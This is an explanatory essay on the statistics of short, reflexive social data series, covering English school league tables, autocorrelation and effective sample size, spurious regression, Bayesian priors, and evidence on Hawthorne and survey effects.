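# Drawing valid conclusions from short data series about people and AI systems that react to being studied

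## What makes a social data series short and reflexive, and why does it matter?

A secondary school in England produces one set of examination results a year, and everyone who works there knows that the government will publish them beside the results of other schools. Newspapers turn the figures into league tables, which parents use to choose schools. A parent who wants to know whether a school is improving has few years of official data to compare. In *Secondary accountability measures* (2025), the Department for Education promised three comparable years for each headline attainment measure, 2022/23 to 2024/25, which it had not been able to show since 2018/19. Progress 8, its measure of how far pupils advance during secondary school, has no values for 2024/25 and 2025/26, because during the COVID-19 pandemic the government cancelled the primary-school tests that set the starting point.

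A social data series is short when it has too few observations over time for large-sample statistical formulas to be reliable, roughly fewer than 50. It is reflexive when its later values depend on how people observed, published or used the earlier ones. This dependence comes from reactivity, a change in what people do because someone observes, measures or predicts them. Crime figures, hospital waiting times and repeated tests of AI systems all have both properties to some degree. An AI test, for example, may have only a few years of results, and developers know which scores the public will look at. The combination matters because the usual remedy for a short series is to wait for more data, but waiting gives people more time to react when the series is reflexive.

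### From past results to future ones

Anyone who uses a school's last few years to predict the next one assumes that the old years represent the new one. In 1739, David Hume asked what could justify assumptions of this kind. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Pure reasoning cannot establish that the future will resemble the past, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from experience already assumes this. Philosophers still disagree about whether Hume's argument has an answer.

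Someone analysing school results does not have to settle that. Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha and John Norton have all argued that no single principle of uniformity stands behind every inference from past to future, and that each inference rests on its own factual assumption. Henderson gives the example of a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, which is no reason to expect them to be under 40 on the next one. A sceptic can still ask what supports each assumption, and what supports that in turn. But the analyst can now ask the much narrower question of whether this process was stable enough, over these years, for past cases to stand in for later ones, and what evidence would count against that.

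Statisticians call a strict version of this assumption exchangeability. Observations are exchangeable if their order makes no difference to their probability, as when someone draws balls from an urn and puts each one back. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from a fixed distribution, though we may not know which one. Few social series come close to this. A school's good years, for example, tend to come in runs.

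### Stability in statistical terms

Stationarity is a weaker condition. A series is stationary if its statistical behaviour (its mean, spread and dependence over time) does not change, so order may matter as long as it always matters in the same way. Yearly throws of one die are an example. England's results at GCSE, the examinations that pupils take at 16, were not stationary in the 2000s because they kept improving. Leckie and Goldstein, in *The limitations of using school league tables to inform school choice*, followed 266 schools in which the share of pupils with at least five good passes rose from 55.2 per cent in 2002 to 60.6 per cent in 2007, so a school that went from 55 to 60 per cent over those years had only kept pace with the others.

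Leckie and Goldstein dealt with the drift by ranking pupils within each year and converting the ranks to a common scale, so that a school's score, called its "school effect", measures how its pupils did relative to similar pupils elsewhere. They assumed that the spread between schools had stayed constant, tested this by comparing 2002 with 2007, and found no sign of a change (p = 0.69). They also had to assume that the link between a school's results five years apart would stay the same in future. Their six cohorts include only one pair that far apart, so they relied on earlier studies to support this assumption. Real analyses usually test some of their assumptions about stability and rely on earlier work for others.

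Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values, and is written ρ when the values are neighbours. Suppose one school's pass rates over six years are 62, 62, 61, 59, 58 and 58, with a mean of 60. To calculate ρ, we multiply each year's deviation from the mean by the next year's, add the five products to get 11, and divide by the sum of the squared deviations, 18, which gives 0.61. If a second school has the same rates in the order 62, 58, 61, 59, 62, 58, the result is −0.72. The two schools have the same mean and spread, but the first school's rates drift down while the second's go up and down, so a sensible forecaster would treat them differently.

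Six points are far too few to estimate ρ precisely for a single school. Leckie and Goldstein therefore estimated a related quantity across schools, the correlation between a school's standing in 2007 and its standing one, two, three, four and five years earlier. The correlations were 0.89, 0.87, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.64. Part of that persistence comes from the kind of pupils a school admits. When they adjusted for each school's intake, the correlations ran from 0.80 down to 0.40.

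A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series. A school's merger with a neighbouring school is probably a break, whereas a flu outbreak that lowers one summer's marks is not. A change in how results are measured can look the same as a break on a chart. The Department for Education is removing its English Baccalaureate measures, which cover a set of academic subjects, from the 2025/26 results onwards. In its consultation document *Key stage 4 performance measures and targeted RISE extension*, the department also proposes revising the mix of subjects behind Progress 8. A school's score could jump under new rules even if its teaching stayed the same.

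Analysts usually express uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range computed by a rule designed to capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. The share in which the rule actually captures it is called coverage. If 114 of a school's 190 pupils pass, which is 60 per cent, the textbook formula gives a 95 per cent interval of about 53 to 67 per cent. The 95 per cent describes the rule's record over many uses. Henderson reports the philosopher Ian Hacking's distinction between a statement that is "usually right" and one that is credible on each occasion. The formula offers only the first, and only if its assumptions hold. If pupils with the same teacher do well or badly together, the formula overstates how much independent evidence they provide, and a nominal 95 per cent interval may have much lower coverage, which a reader cannot see from the interval itself.

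### Reacting to the measurement and reacting to the result

Teachers may change what they do because an examiner will mark their pupils' papers, even if nobody outside the school sees the marks. This is reactivity to measurement. Publishing the marks can prompt further changes. Parents may avoid a school near the bottom of the table, which changes its intake, and its head teacher may concentrate on whichever figure newspapers use to rank schools. Published forecasts can also change behaviour. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, discusses an example from the philosopher Roger Buck in which an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and switch land to other crops, so the glut never comes.

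For Harel, a response to a prediction counts as reactivity only if someone comes to believe the prediction and acts on that belief in pursuit of a goal. Suppose a scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about science will appear next year, and the prediction comes true only because newspapers report on it. Harel does not count this, since the editors could report the prediction without any view on whether it was right. The test is useful because it separates people adapting to information from side effects of releasing it, although both can spoil a data series. It also requires agents, and Harel concludes that only human beings have been reactive in this sense so far, but that reactivity is not limited to them in principle.

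Results also change for reasons unrelated to being watched, such as a new housing estate that alters a school's intake or an examination paper that is easier than the last. Separating these changes from reactivity requires a comparison with a place where the watching differed. England and Wales both published school tables from 1992 to 2001. In July 2001 the Welsh government stopped, while England went on publishing and Welsh pupils went on sitting the same examinations. Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, compared the change in Welsh results with the change in English ones, a design that economists call difference-in-differences. This comparison cancels out anything that affected both countries equally, such as an easy paper.

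Burgess and colleagues estimated that ending publication of the tables lowered Welsh pupils' results by 1.92 GCSE grades each, summed across all subjects, and the share with five good passes by 3.4 percentage points. They found no effect for schools in the top quarter of the tables. The estimate assumes that results in the two countries would have moved in parallel had Wales kept its tables, and the pattern over time casts a little doubt on that. The estimated loss peaked at 3.88 grades in 2006 and fell to 2.03 by 2008, and England had introduced new vocational qualifications in 2005, two years before Wales did. Burgess and colleagues thought this mattered little, because such qualifications supplied only 4.3 per cent of the median English pupil's points in 2006. That seems a fair defence of the average loss but a weaker defence of the peak.

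### Keynes's dilemma

In 1941 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote to Tjalling Koopmans, who worked on the statistics of business cycles, about an article Koopmans had sent him. Keynes thought that researchers could rarely avoid one of two problems. Either they have too few observations, or they have to spread their observations over such a long period that they "cannot rely on the stability of the environment". *Should-Read* (DeLong, 2017) reprints the passage.

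A short series gives an imprecise estimate, but adding older data can bias the estimate if the underlying level has changed. Suppose a school's pass rate varies randomly around its underlying level with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently from year to year. The level was 56 for 15 years and has been 60 for the last five. An analyst who uses only the last five years gets an interval of about 60 ± 2.6, which is wide but centred near the present level. Using all 20 years narrows the interval to ± 1.3 but centres it on about 57, so it would contain the present level in fewer than one sample in a hundred.

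The article was probably Koopmans's *The Logic of Econometric Business-Cycle Research* (1941). Koopmans did restrict his problem to periods without important changes in economic structure, or with changes that anyone could readily recognise. Keynes's point is that each cut to the period leaves fewer observations. Koopmans also stressed that nobody can rerun the same years in the same country. He concluded that the data alone can only rule out explanations, and that any positive conclusion is conditional on further information, which might come from theory, other countries or a plausible hypothesis.

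Some economists of the time went further and doubted that probability theory applied to economic series at all, because successive observations are not independent. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, replied that they need not be, since one can treat a whole series of n values as a single observation of n variables that follow a joint probability law. This answers the objection but leaves the investigator with a sample of one. To forecast from it, the investigator must assume a good deal about the law, usually some form of stationarity. Keynes had also criticised Jan Tinbergen's early statistical models of the economy, but he did not reject such work outright. Garrone and Marchionatti (2009), in *Keynes on economic method*, conclude that he objected to statistical inference by people who had not first tried to find out whether their material suited it.

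Reactivity makes the dilemma worse. In Keynes's version, the environment changes independently of the research, and a lucky researcher may find a long stable period. When schools react to league tables, each extra year of data requires another year of league tables, so collecting the data helps cause the instability. The researcher also cannot safely fit more observations into a short period, say by testing pupils every month, because monthly tests would change the teaching more than yearly ones do. Adding more schools helps with random variation but not with reactivity, because they all react to the same tables at the same time.

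Schools might adapt to publication within a few years, after which their results could be roughly stationary again. The analyst would still have to discard the years of adjustment, which is a heavy loss when the whole series has six points.

### What the inference is about

How much damage reactivity does depends on what the investigator wants to know. Describing what happened in a given period is the least demanding aim. A record of the grades pupils received in 2007 still describes what they received, however league tables had affected their teachers. For that cohort, Leckie and Goldstein could distinguish 168 of their 266 schools (63.2 per cent) from the average. Reactivity threatens a description mainly when it distorts the measure, for instance when coaching raises marks without raising the knowledge they are meant to reflect.

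It is harder to know what would have happened without observation, because no one has a record of it. The Welsh study comes close to showing what would have happened if results had not been published, but not what would have happened without measurement, because pupils in both countries sat examinations throughout. A country that stopped examining its pupils would have had no results to compare.

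Parents choosing a school need to forecast its results. In 2008 they had the results of 2007 to go on, for a child who would sit GCSEs in 2014. When Leckie and Goldstein allowed for that gap, the number of schools they could distinguish from the average fell from 168 to 9. This follows from their formulas. If σ² is the variance of school effects and r is the correlation between a school's present and future effects, the best forecast of a school's future effect is r times its present one, and the forecast error has variance σ²(1 − r²) even with unlimited pupils. With σ² = 0.046 and r = 0.64, a 95 per cent interval extends about 0.32 either side of the forecast. A school's present effect must therefore be at least 0.32/0.64 = 0.5 from the average, or about 2.35 standard deviations, for its forecast to be distinguishable from the average. The true threshold is probably higher, because 0.64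 is the correlation over five years and the gap was seven.

That calculation also assumes that parents who act on the tables will not change how persistent school differences are. Policy can also change, sometimes because of the research. According to the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*, the university's own account of its influence, widespread public reporting of the Welsh findings contributed to the reversal of the Welsh policy in 2011. A forecaster who used those findings in 2010 to project Welsh results without league tables would have assumed the continuation of a policy that the findings helped to end.

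## How much can a short series show even if nobody reacts to it?

Suppose a school records its pass rate for 20 years, shows the figures to nobody and changes nothing because of them. Any weakness in the conclusions then comes from the series being short. With the standard deviation of 3 points used earlier, 20 independent results give an interval of ± 1.3 points. Real results rarely vary independently, because a strong department or an able intake stays for several years. Twenty years of results therefore give far less information than 20 independent observations, and the dependence is hard to measure in such a short series.

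### What 20 dependent years are worth

The simplest model of dependence is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1). Each year's deviation from the long-run mean equals ρ times the previous year's deviation plus a new random shock. With ρ = 0.6, a school that is 5 points above its mean this year will on average be 3 points above it next year and 1.8 points the year after. Results k years apart have a correlation of ρᵏ.

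The variance of an average of n results is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of years, divided by n². Each year paired with itself contributes σ², the variance of a single result. There are n − k pairs of years that lie k apart, and each contributes σ²ρᵏ twice. Collecting the terms gives the exact variance of the mean:

Var(mean) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρᵏ], summing over k from 1 to n − 1.

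For independent data the bracket equals 1. Dividing n by the bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information about the mean. If the series is much longer than the span over which its values stay correlated, the factor 1 − k/n is close to 1 wherever ρᵏ is not negligible. The bracket is then about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), so the effective sample size is roughly n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Zięba (2010), in *Effective number of observations and unbiased estimators of variance for autocorrelated data*, gives both the exact and the approximate form and traces the idea back to at least 1935.

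With n = 20 and ρ = 0.6, the approximation gives an effective sample size of 20 × 0.4/1.6 = 5. The exact bracket, 3.625, gives 5.5. A correct 95 per cent interval for the school's mean is therefore about ± 2.5 points, almost the same as the ± 2.6 calculated earlier for five independent years. An analyst who assumes independence would report ± 1.3, which would contain the true mean in only about 70 per cent of samples. The table shows how both figures change with ρ.

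| ρ | Effective observations out of 20, approximate | Effective observations out of 20, exact | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval that assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 44% |

These coverage figures assume that the analyst knows σ. In practice the analyst has to estimate it from the same 20 results, and the estimate tends to be too low because the sample mean shifts with the series and so lies closer to the data than the true mean does. Zięba's formula for this bias implies that the usual sample variance in the example averages only 86 per cent of the true variance. Accounting for this bias, and for the scatter in the estimate of σ, lowers the 70 per cent coverage by a few more points.

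Collecting data for more years narrows the interval slowly. A twenty-first year adds about a quarter of an effective observation, and halving the interval's width would take about 86 years of data in all. Measuring more often within the same 20 years adds very little if each measurement is a snapshot of something that drifts continuously. Zięba shows that the effective number of observations then approaches a ceiling set by the length of the period and the memory of the process. In the example, 240 monthly results would be worth 5.7 independent observations, against 5.5 for the 20 yearly ones. More frequent measurement is useful mainly when each result contains separate measurement noise, which averaging can reduce.

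If the school averages 60 over twenty such years, we can still rule out a long-run level of 55 fairly confidently, but not one of 58.

### Estimating the dependence from the same series

So far the analyst has known that ρ is 0.6. Someone with only the 20 results would have to estimate it, and the estimate will usually be too low. This is partly because the analyst measures deviations from the sample mean, which forces them to sum to zero. If a school spent most of the 20 years above its long-run level, an analyst who knew that level would see a long run of positive deviations. Measured from its 20-year average, many of those deviations become negative, and some of the persistence disappears. Even when the data are independent and the true ρ is zero, this constraint makes the deviations slightly negatively correlated, so the expected estimate of ρ is about −1/n.

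When the mean also has to be estimated, the common estimators of ρ have a total bias of about −(1 + 3ρ)/n. At n = 20 and ρ = 0.6 that is −0.14, so the estimates average about 0.46. If the analyst knew the mean, the bias would be only about −2ρ/n, or −0.06. Entering 0.46 in the approximate formula gives 7.4 effective observations instead of the correct 5.5, and an interval of ± 2.2 instead of ± 2.5. That interval would cover the true mean about 91 per cent of the time if the estimate of ρ were always 0.46. But estimates from 20 observations vary around their average with a standard deviation of roughly 0.18. An analyst who gets 0.28, one standard deviation below the average, will calculate 11 effective observations, and an interval that narrow covers the true mean only about 83 per cent of the time.

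Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, tested whether a better estimator would solve the problem. They generated series of 10, 25, 40, 50 and 100 observations with known values of ρ from −0.9 to 0.9, with at least 2,000 series for each combination of length and ρ, and estimated ρ in six ways. The first was r₁, the formula used earlier for the two six-year schools. The second was the C-statistic, which adjusts r₁ using the first and last observations. The third was least squares, which regresses each value on the one before, and the fourth was maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed series most probable. The last two were Bayesian estimates with different prior distributions for ρ.

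At 10 observations, all six estimators did badly. For positive ρ, which is usual in social data, r₁ had the largest bias and the Bayesian estimates the smallest. Least squares sometimes gave values beyond 1, which would mean that the series grows without limit. It did so in 15 per cent of the series with a true ρ of 0.9. At 25 observations or more, one of the Bayesian estimates had the least bias at every value of ρ, but it also varied the most in the middle of the range. The r₁ estimates generally varied the least, so switching to another estimator to reduce the known bias adds random error.

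The results on power, the chance that a test detects autocorrelation when it exists, matter more for everyday practice. With 10 observations, no method reached 80 per cent power for any positive ρ up to 0.9. With 25, one Bayesian estimate reached it at ρ = 0.6 and the other five methods only at 0.7. Even 100 observations were enough only when ρ was at least 0.3 in either direction. Many analysts test for autocorrelation first and use the ordinary formula if they find none. In a series of 20 with ρ = 0.6, most of these methods would miss the autocorrelation more than one time in five, and the analyst would then report the interval with 70 per cent coverage.

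These simulations also assumed that the analyst used the right model. In a second experiment, Krone and colleagues let part of each random shock carry over directly into the next observation and fitted an AR(1) model that ignored this. The size of the carry-over affected the errors more than the choice of estimator or the length of the series (25 or 50 observations) did.

An analyst can correct the bias by solving the approximate formula for ρ, which turns an estimate of 0.46 back into 0.6 but also multiplies the random error by 20/17. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue, 2020) describes a more accurate correction, built by simulating 10,000 series for each of 191 values of ρ and fitting a curve from the estimates back to the true values. For maximum likelihood at 15 observations, this cut the average bias from −0.080 to −0.0015 but raised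 the variance from 0.055 to 0.084. The typical total error (root mean squared) grew slightly, from 0.263 to 0.286. At 30 observations, the correction removed nearly all the bias and the total error hardly changed. An analyst with 15 observations might still want the correction, because underestimating ρ makes intervals too narrow, which is usually the more harmful mistake.

### Unrelated series that seem related

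Dependence within each of two series can make them look related when they aren't. Yule (1926) compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. The correlation was 0.95, according to *Nonsense! Correlations!* (2014), a post on a statistics blog. Yule called it "simply sheer nonsense", as quoted in *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016). Both quantities fell over the period, and the 46 yearly values mostly repeat that one fact, but the ordinary test treats them as 46 separate pieces of evidence for a link.

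This can happen even without a steady trend. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random step, so the steps accumulate and ρ is in effect 1. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated pairs of independent random walks with 50 observations each and regressed one on the other. By the standard test at the 5 per cent level, the result was significant for 76 of 100 pairs. With five unrelated explanatory series instead of one, the rate was 96 per cent, and the regressions seemed to explain 59 per cent of the variation on average. Granger and Newbold estimated that, with one explanatory series, the t-statistic (a coefficient divided by its standard error) would have to exceed about 11.2 to count as significant, rather than the textbook value of about 2.

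Series that depend less strongly on their own past cause a milder version of the same problem. *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series* (Granger, Hyung and Jeon, 1998) showed that for two independent AR(1) series with autocorrelations ρ₁ and ρ₂, the t-statistic in large samples has variance (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)/(1 − ρ₁ρ₂). The ordinary test assumes a variance of 1, which is correct if either series is independent over time, because ρ₁ρ₂ is then zero. If both autocorrelations are 0.6, the variance is 2.125 and the test finds a false relationship about 18 per cent of the time. In the paper's simulations, the rate was about 13 per cent when both were 0.5 and about 52 per cent when both were 0.9.

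A longer series does not solve this problem. Granger and colleagues found nearly the same rates with 10,000 observations as with 100, but for random walks the rate rose from 77 to almost 98 per cent. In *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, Zhu and Xie (2026) cite earlier work showing that the correlation between two independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, however long they run. They also studied distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is designed to detect any form of dependence. It averaged 0.51 between independent random walks of 50 observations and 0.50 between walks of 5,000.

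Replacing the values with their ranks does not help either. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, found that the usual tests of rank correlation wrongly rejected independence about 94 per cent of the time at 2,000 observations. For Spearman's coefficient, the most common rank correlation, the ordinary threshold at that length is 0.044, while a threshold that allows for random walks is about 0.81. A correlation as high as Yule's would probably pass even the stricter threshold, because it does not allow for lasting trends in both series.

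*Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* (McCallum, 2010) objects that a competent analyst would never stop at such a regression, because its residuals, the part of the data it leaves unexplained, are strongly autocorrelated. In the paper's simulations of random walks with 50 observations, a standard diagnostic gave a clear warning 99.5 per cent of the time. Re-estimating the regression with an AR(1) model for the residuals reduced false findings from 67 per cent to 8.75 per cent. With 100 observations, the rate after re-estimation was 6.6 per cent.

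The objection is sound for series of 100 or more observations, and it suggests that many published nonsense correlations came from avoidable carelessness. It is less reassuring for short series, because the repair depends on estimates of the residuals' autocorrelation, which tend to be too low in short series. McCallum's simulations also include no series shorter than 50 observations. When he tried series that combined a random walk with short-lived disturbances, the AR(1) repair still produced about 17 per cent false findings at 50 observations, and a fuller model of the residuals produced 13.5 per cent.

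### Trend or random walk?

The right repair depends on the kind of series. If a school's pass rate has risen for 20 years, it may be fluctuating around a rising line, so that a bad year is weak evidence about the distant future. Or it may be following a random walk. In that case the rate has no tendency to return to its earlier path after a bad year, and forecasts grow more uncertain the further ahead they extend.

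Suppose the pass rate changes by a random amount each year, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it has no underlying tendency to rise or fall, it will typically be 2 × √20 = 8.9 points from where it started after 20 years. If it also drifts upward by half a point a year, the expected rise is 10 points, which is hardly more than chance alone often produces. The drift would not equal 1.96 standard errors until about 61 years had passed, and even then it would go undetected in half of all samples. Taking more measurements between the first and last years would not help, because the best estimate of the drift in a random walk is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps.

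An analyst could instead ask whether ρ is below 1, since the series then returns to its mean or trend line. But the estimates are again biased downward. With 20 observations and a true ρ of 0.9, they average about 0.72. With a true ρ of 0.6, they average 0.46 and scatter by 0.18. An estimate of 0.6 would be unremarkable for either value, yet the 20 observations are worth 5.5 independent ones if ρ is 0.6 and 1.8 if it is 0.9. At 15 observations, the correction by Sørbye and colleagues moves any estimate above 0.5 to nearly 1, so moderate persistence becomes very hard to tell from a random walk. Removing a fitted trend line first makes this even harder, because the line absorbs some of the wandering and leaves residuals that look more stable than the process is. The same ambiguity makes a broken trend hard to distinguish from ordinary drift when a trend line is fitted to a few years of AI test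 scores.

Granger and Newbold recommended analysing the changes from one period to the next when a series is highly autocorrelated. This turns a random walk into its independent steps, and in their simulations the rate of false findings fell to between 2 and 10 per cent. They cited a regression of British consumption on the money stock and autonomous spending (spending that does not depend on current income) for 1947 to 1962. Adjusted for the number of variables, the share of variation explained was 0.99 for levels and −0.03 for changes. The near-perfect fit for levels was therefore poor evidence of a link, although there may still have been a modest one that 15 yearly changes could easily miss.

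Analysing year-to-year changes instead of levels creates a problem if the series was really fluctuating independently around a straight line. Successive changes then have a correlation of −0.5, because a high year produces a rise followed by a fall. Granger and Newbold suggested fitting both levels and changes and interpreting the results together. When the two disagree, a short series often can't show which to believe.

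### What a prior can add

A Bayesian analyst can respond to much of this by using a prior distribution. Koopmans argued that positive conclusions need information from outside the data, and a prior supplies it explicitly. The prior describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity was before the series was observed, and Bayes' theorem combines it with the series to give a posterior distribution. The method still works with five observations, and its intervals do not rely on large-sample formulas.

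When estimating a mean, a prior with standard deviation τ counts for σ²/τ² independent observations, where σ is the standard deviation of a single year. Suppose the school's 20 results average 60, with σ = 3, and experience with similar schools suggests a level of 55. Because the years are dependent, the 20 results count for only 5.5 independent observations. A wide prior with τ = 4 counts for 9/16 of an observation, and the combined estimate is 59.5. A narrow prior with τ = 1 counts for nine observations and gives 56.9. If the 20 years had been independent, the same narrow prior would have given 58.4, so dependence makes the choice of prior matter more.

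The confident prior may be quite reasonable if it comes from many comparable schools, but it has to describe the right quantity. Leckie and Goldstein's correlation of 0.89 between neighbouring years partly reflects lasting differences between schools, so using it as a prior for how slowly one school returns to its own average would exaggerate the persistence.

Priors that sound neutral also affect the estimate. Krone and colleagues compared a flat prior, which treats every ρ between −1 and 1 as equally likely, with a "reference" prior that gives more weight to values near the two ends. They also varied the priors for the mean and the spread. With 10 observations and a true ρ of 0.5, the average estimates ranged from 0.37 to 0.42 with the flat prior and from 0.45 to 0.53 with the reference prior. With the reference prior, widening the prior for the mean alone raised the average estimate of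 ρ from 0.46 to 0.53. Krone and colleagues reasonably considered such differences small beside the scatter between samples, which was about 0.25 or more. But they then chose priors close to the values that had generated their data, which an analyst of real data cannot do.

Even the way an analyst treats the first observation can change the estimate of ρ. Jarociński and Marcet (2014), in *Contrasting Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Autoregressions*, examined the belief that a Bayesian with a flat prior has no reason to correct the downward bias in ρ. They simulated series of 100 observations and looked at those with a least-squares estimate of 0.95. The Bayesian estimate was about 0.97 if the analyst assumed that the first value came from the same process as the rest, but stayed at 0.95 if the analyst treated that value as unrelated to the process. With 100 observations, an increase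 in ρ from 0.95 to 0.97 reduces the effective sample size from 3.2 to 2.2.

Two analysts of the school's 20 results could disagree by much more. Suppose both estimate ρ at 0.46 and correct it to 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.21. One expects school results to have little memory and centres the prior on 0.3, while the other expects long memory and centres it on 0.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. Combining prior and data in the usual way gives the first analyst a ρ of about 0.36 and the second about 0.76. The first therefore has 10 effective observations and an interval of ± 1.9 points for the school's mean, while the second has 3.3 and an interval of ± 3.2. More years of results would eventually bring their estimates together, provided the process stayed the same in the meantime.

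## How much do people change when they are measured?

Researchers often call any change that comes from being studied a "Hawthorne effect", after the Hawthorne Works, a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago. From 1924 to 1927, engineers there varied the lighting to see whether workers produced more in brighter rooms. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, concluded that the pattern textbooks report from these experiments was fictional. In the textbook account, output rose with every change, even when the engineers dimmed the rooms, because the workers were responding to the attention. Levitt and List found the lighting data in two archives. Nobody had formally analysed the data before, and most scholars believed that the records no longer existed.

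The records cover three rooms where women assembled relays and wound coils. All three rooms took part in the first winter, but only one continued from February 1926. The engineers made every lighting change on a Monday, because the factory closed on Sundays. Output rose as sharply on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same as on Mondays when it changed, because Saturday output was always very low. In the second year, output in the remaining room peaked about 20 per cent above its starting level, but output also rose in the two rooms that had left the experiment. When the engineers paused the experiment for the summer, output fell in all three rooms, as it had the summer before.

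Levitt and List found that output was 3 to 4 per cent higher during the experiments than before them, after allowing for trends, weather and the amount of light. The difference disappeared when they also controlled for monthly variation in each room. That stricter comparison can detect a sudden change when an experiment starts or stops but would miss one that built up over months, so a slow effect remains possible. The records cover hundreds of days but provide essentially one useful comparison, between a room where the experiments continued and two where they stopped. Anything else that changed in the first room would therefore look like a response to being studied.

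### Observation and questions

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure the effect, all but one from the health sciences. Some researchers observed people or told them they were in a study, while others asked them about their behaviour. Twelve of the studies found at least one statistically significant effect.

The review expresses the effect as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. Across the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes, the ratio was 1.17, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.06 to 1.30. At that ratio, if half of a group would do something unobserved, about 54 per cent would do it when observed. But the five randomised trials alone gave a ratio of 1.06 (0.98 to 1.14), which would raise 50 per cent to about 51.5 per cent, while the four observational studies gave 1.29.

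*Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in 15 later studies. The odds ratio was 1.80 in the five observational studies, 1.08 in the six randomised trials, and 1.04 in the eight studies with the stronger evidence. Some of what it counted is not reactivity in the sense used here, because two of the studies compared people who agreed to take part in research with people who refused, and those groups may well differ before anyone studies them.

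They became interested in the subject through their own trial of waiting-room posters for flu vaccination, with 10,597 patients in France. The posters made no difference, but vaccination rose by about 3 per cent in both the poster and control groups while it fell by 2.4 per cent in the surrounding district. Comparing the two groups could not have shown whether being studied changed behaviour, because the researchers were studying both.

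To detect whether measuring people changes them, researchers need a comparison group that they leave alone until they measure the outcome. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 such randomised comparisons, with about 104,000 people. Asking people about a health behaviour, or their attitudes to it, changed the behaviour by an average of 0.06 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.09), enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. Some evidence suggested that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The average effect was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) in the six studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, and 0.09 in the other 37.

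Selective publication may not explain the whole effect, because the registered and unregistered studies also covered different behaviours. Five of the six registered studies concerned drinking, sexual behaviour, health checks, bowel-cancer screening and organ donation. Among the behaviours with a statistically significant effect, the largest effects were for flossing (0.50, from two studies with 157 people) and physical activity (0.21), which people can change on their own the same day. The average effect in the 22 studies with a low risk of bias was also small and positive (0.07). The effect seems to be real but very small, and concentrated in a few behaviours.

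### What moved and what did not

Household surveys are longer and more intrusive than most health questionnaires. In *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates*, Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011) report five field studies in which they chose at random whom to survey, then measured behaviour without relying on what people told them. The surveys increased use of water-treatment products and take-up of medical insurance, but had no detectable effect on borrowing from small lenders. Frequent questions about diarrhoea also biased an estimate of the benefit of cleaner water sources.

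According to a World Bank blog post about the research, *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation*, households surveyed in one Philippine study were 25 per cent more likely to take out insurance, even when the offer came months later. At most six of the hundreds of questions concerned insurance, so the households could hardly have guessed what the researchers wanted. Zwane and colleagues suggested that the interview reminded people of something they had neglected, whereas they were already thinking about borrowing. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them.

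*The Impact of Being Surveyed on the Adoption of Agricultural Technology* (Treurniet, 2021) looked for the same effect among 2,572 farmers in eastern Kenya. Maize there often contains aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. A research project was about to sell the farmers a product that prevents it, but could not afford to interview everyone first, so it chose whom to interview at random. The interview had up to 158 questions, at most nine of them about aflatoxin. About two months later, project staff recorded who bought the product. Being interviewed raised the share who bought it by 9.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 16. Only 12 per cent of farmers not selected for interview bought any, although that group included more people who had missed an earlier meeting.

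Half of the farmers' groups also had the chance to sell safe maize at a higher price. Among farmers who were not interviewed, this offer raised purchases by 0.27 kg per farmer, a statistically significant increase. Among those who were, the increase was 0.08 kg and could easily have been due to chance. A researcher who had interviewed everybody might have concluded that the higher price did not work. The difference between the two estimates could also have been due to chance, so Treurniet could not show that the interviews had weakened the effect of the price. He also could not tell whether the interviews had their effect by drawing attention to aflatoxin or by suggesting what the researchers approved of.

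### Changed behaviour and changed answers

The Kenyan sales records show what farmers bought, but most surveys record only what people report. Repeated questions can change those reports without changing behaviour. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) treats changes in reports and changes in behaviour as separate types of reactivity. Michelson (2023), in *Reflexive Measurement*, similarly distinguishes measurement that alters the phenomenon from measurement that alters only the data. His example of the second is the 2020 United States census. President Trump had repeatedly raised the possibility of a citizenship question, and Michelson calculates that the number of Hispanic people missing from the census more than tripled from 2010. Their ages and incomes were the same whether or not they responded. The COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted that census,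 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the president's remarks. It still shows why subtracting a constant error may not repair the data, since the people who stop responding may differ from those who continue.

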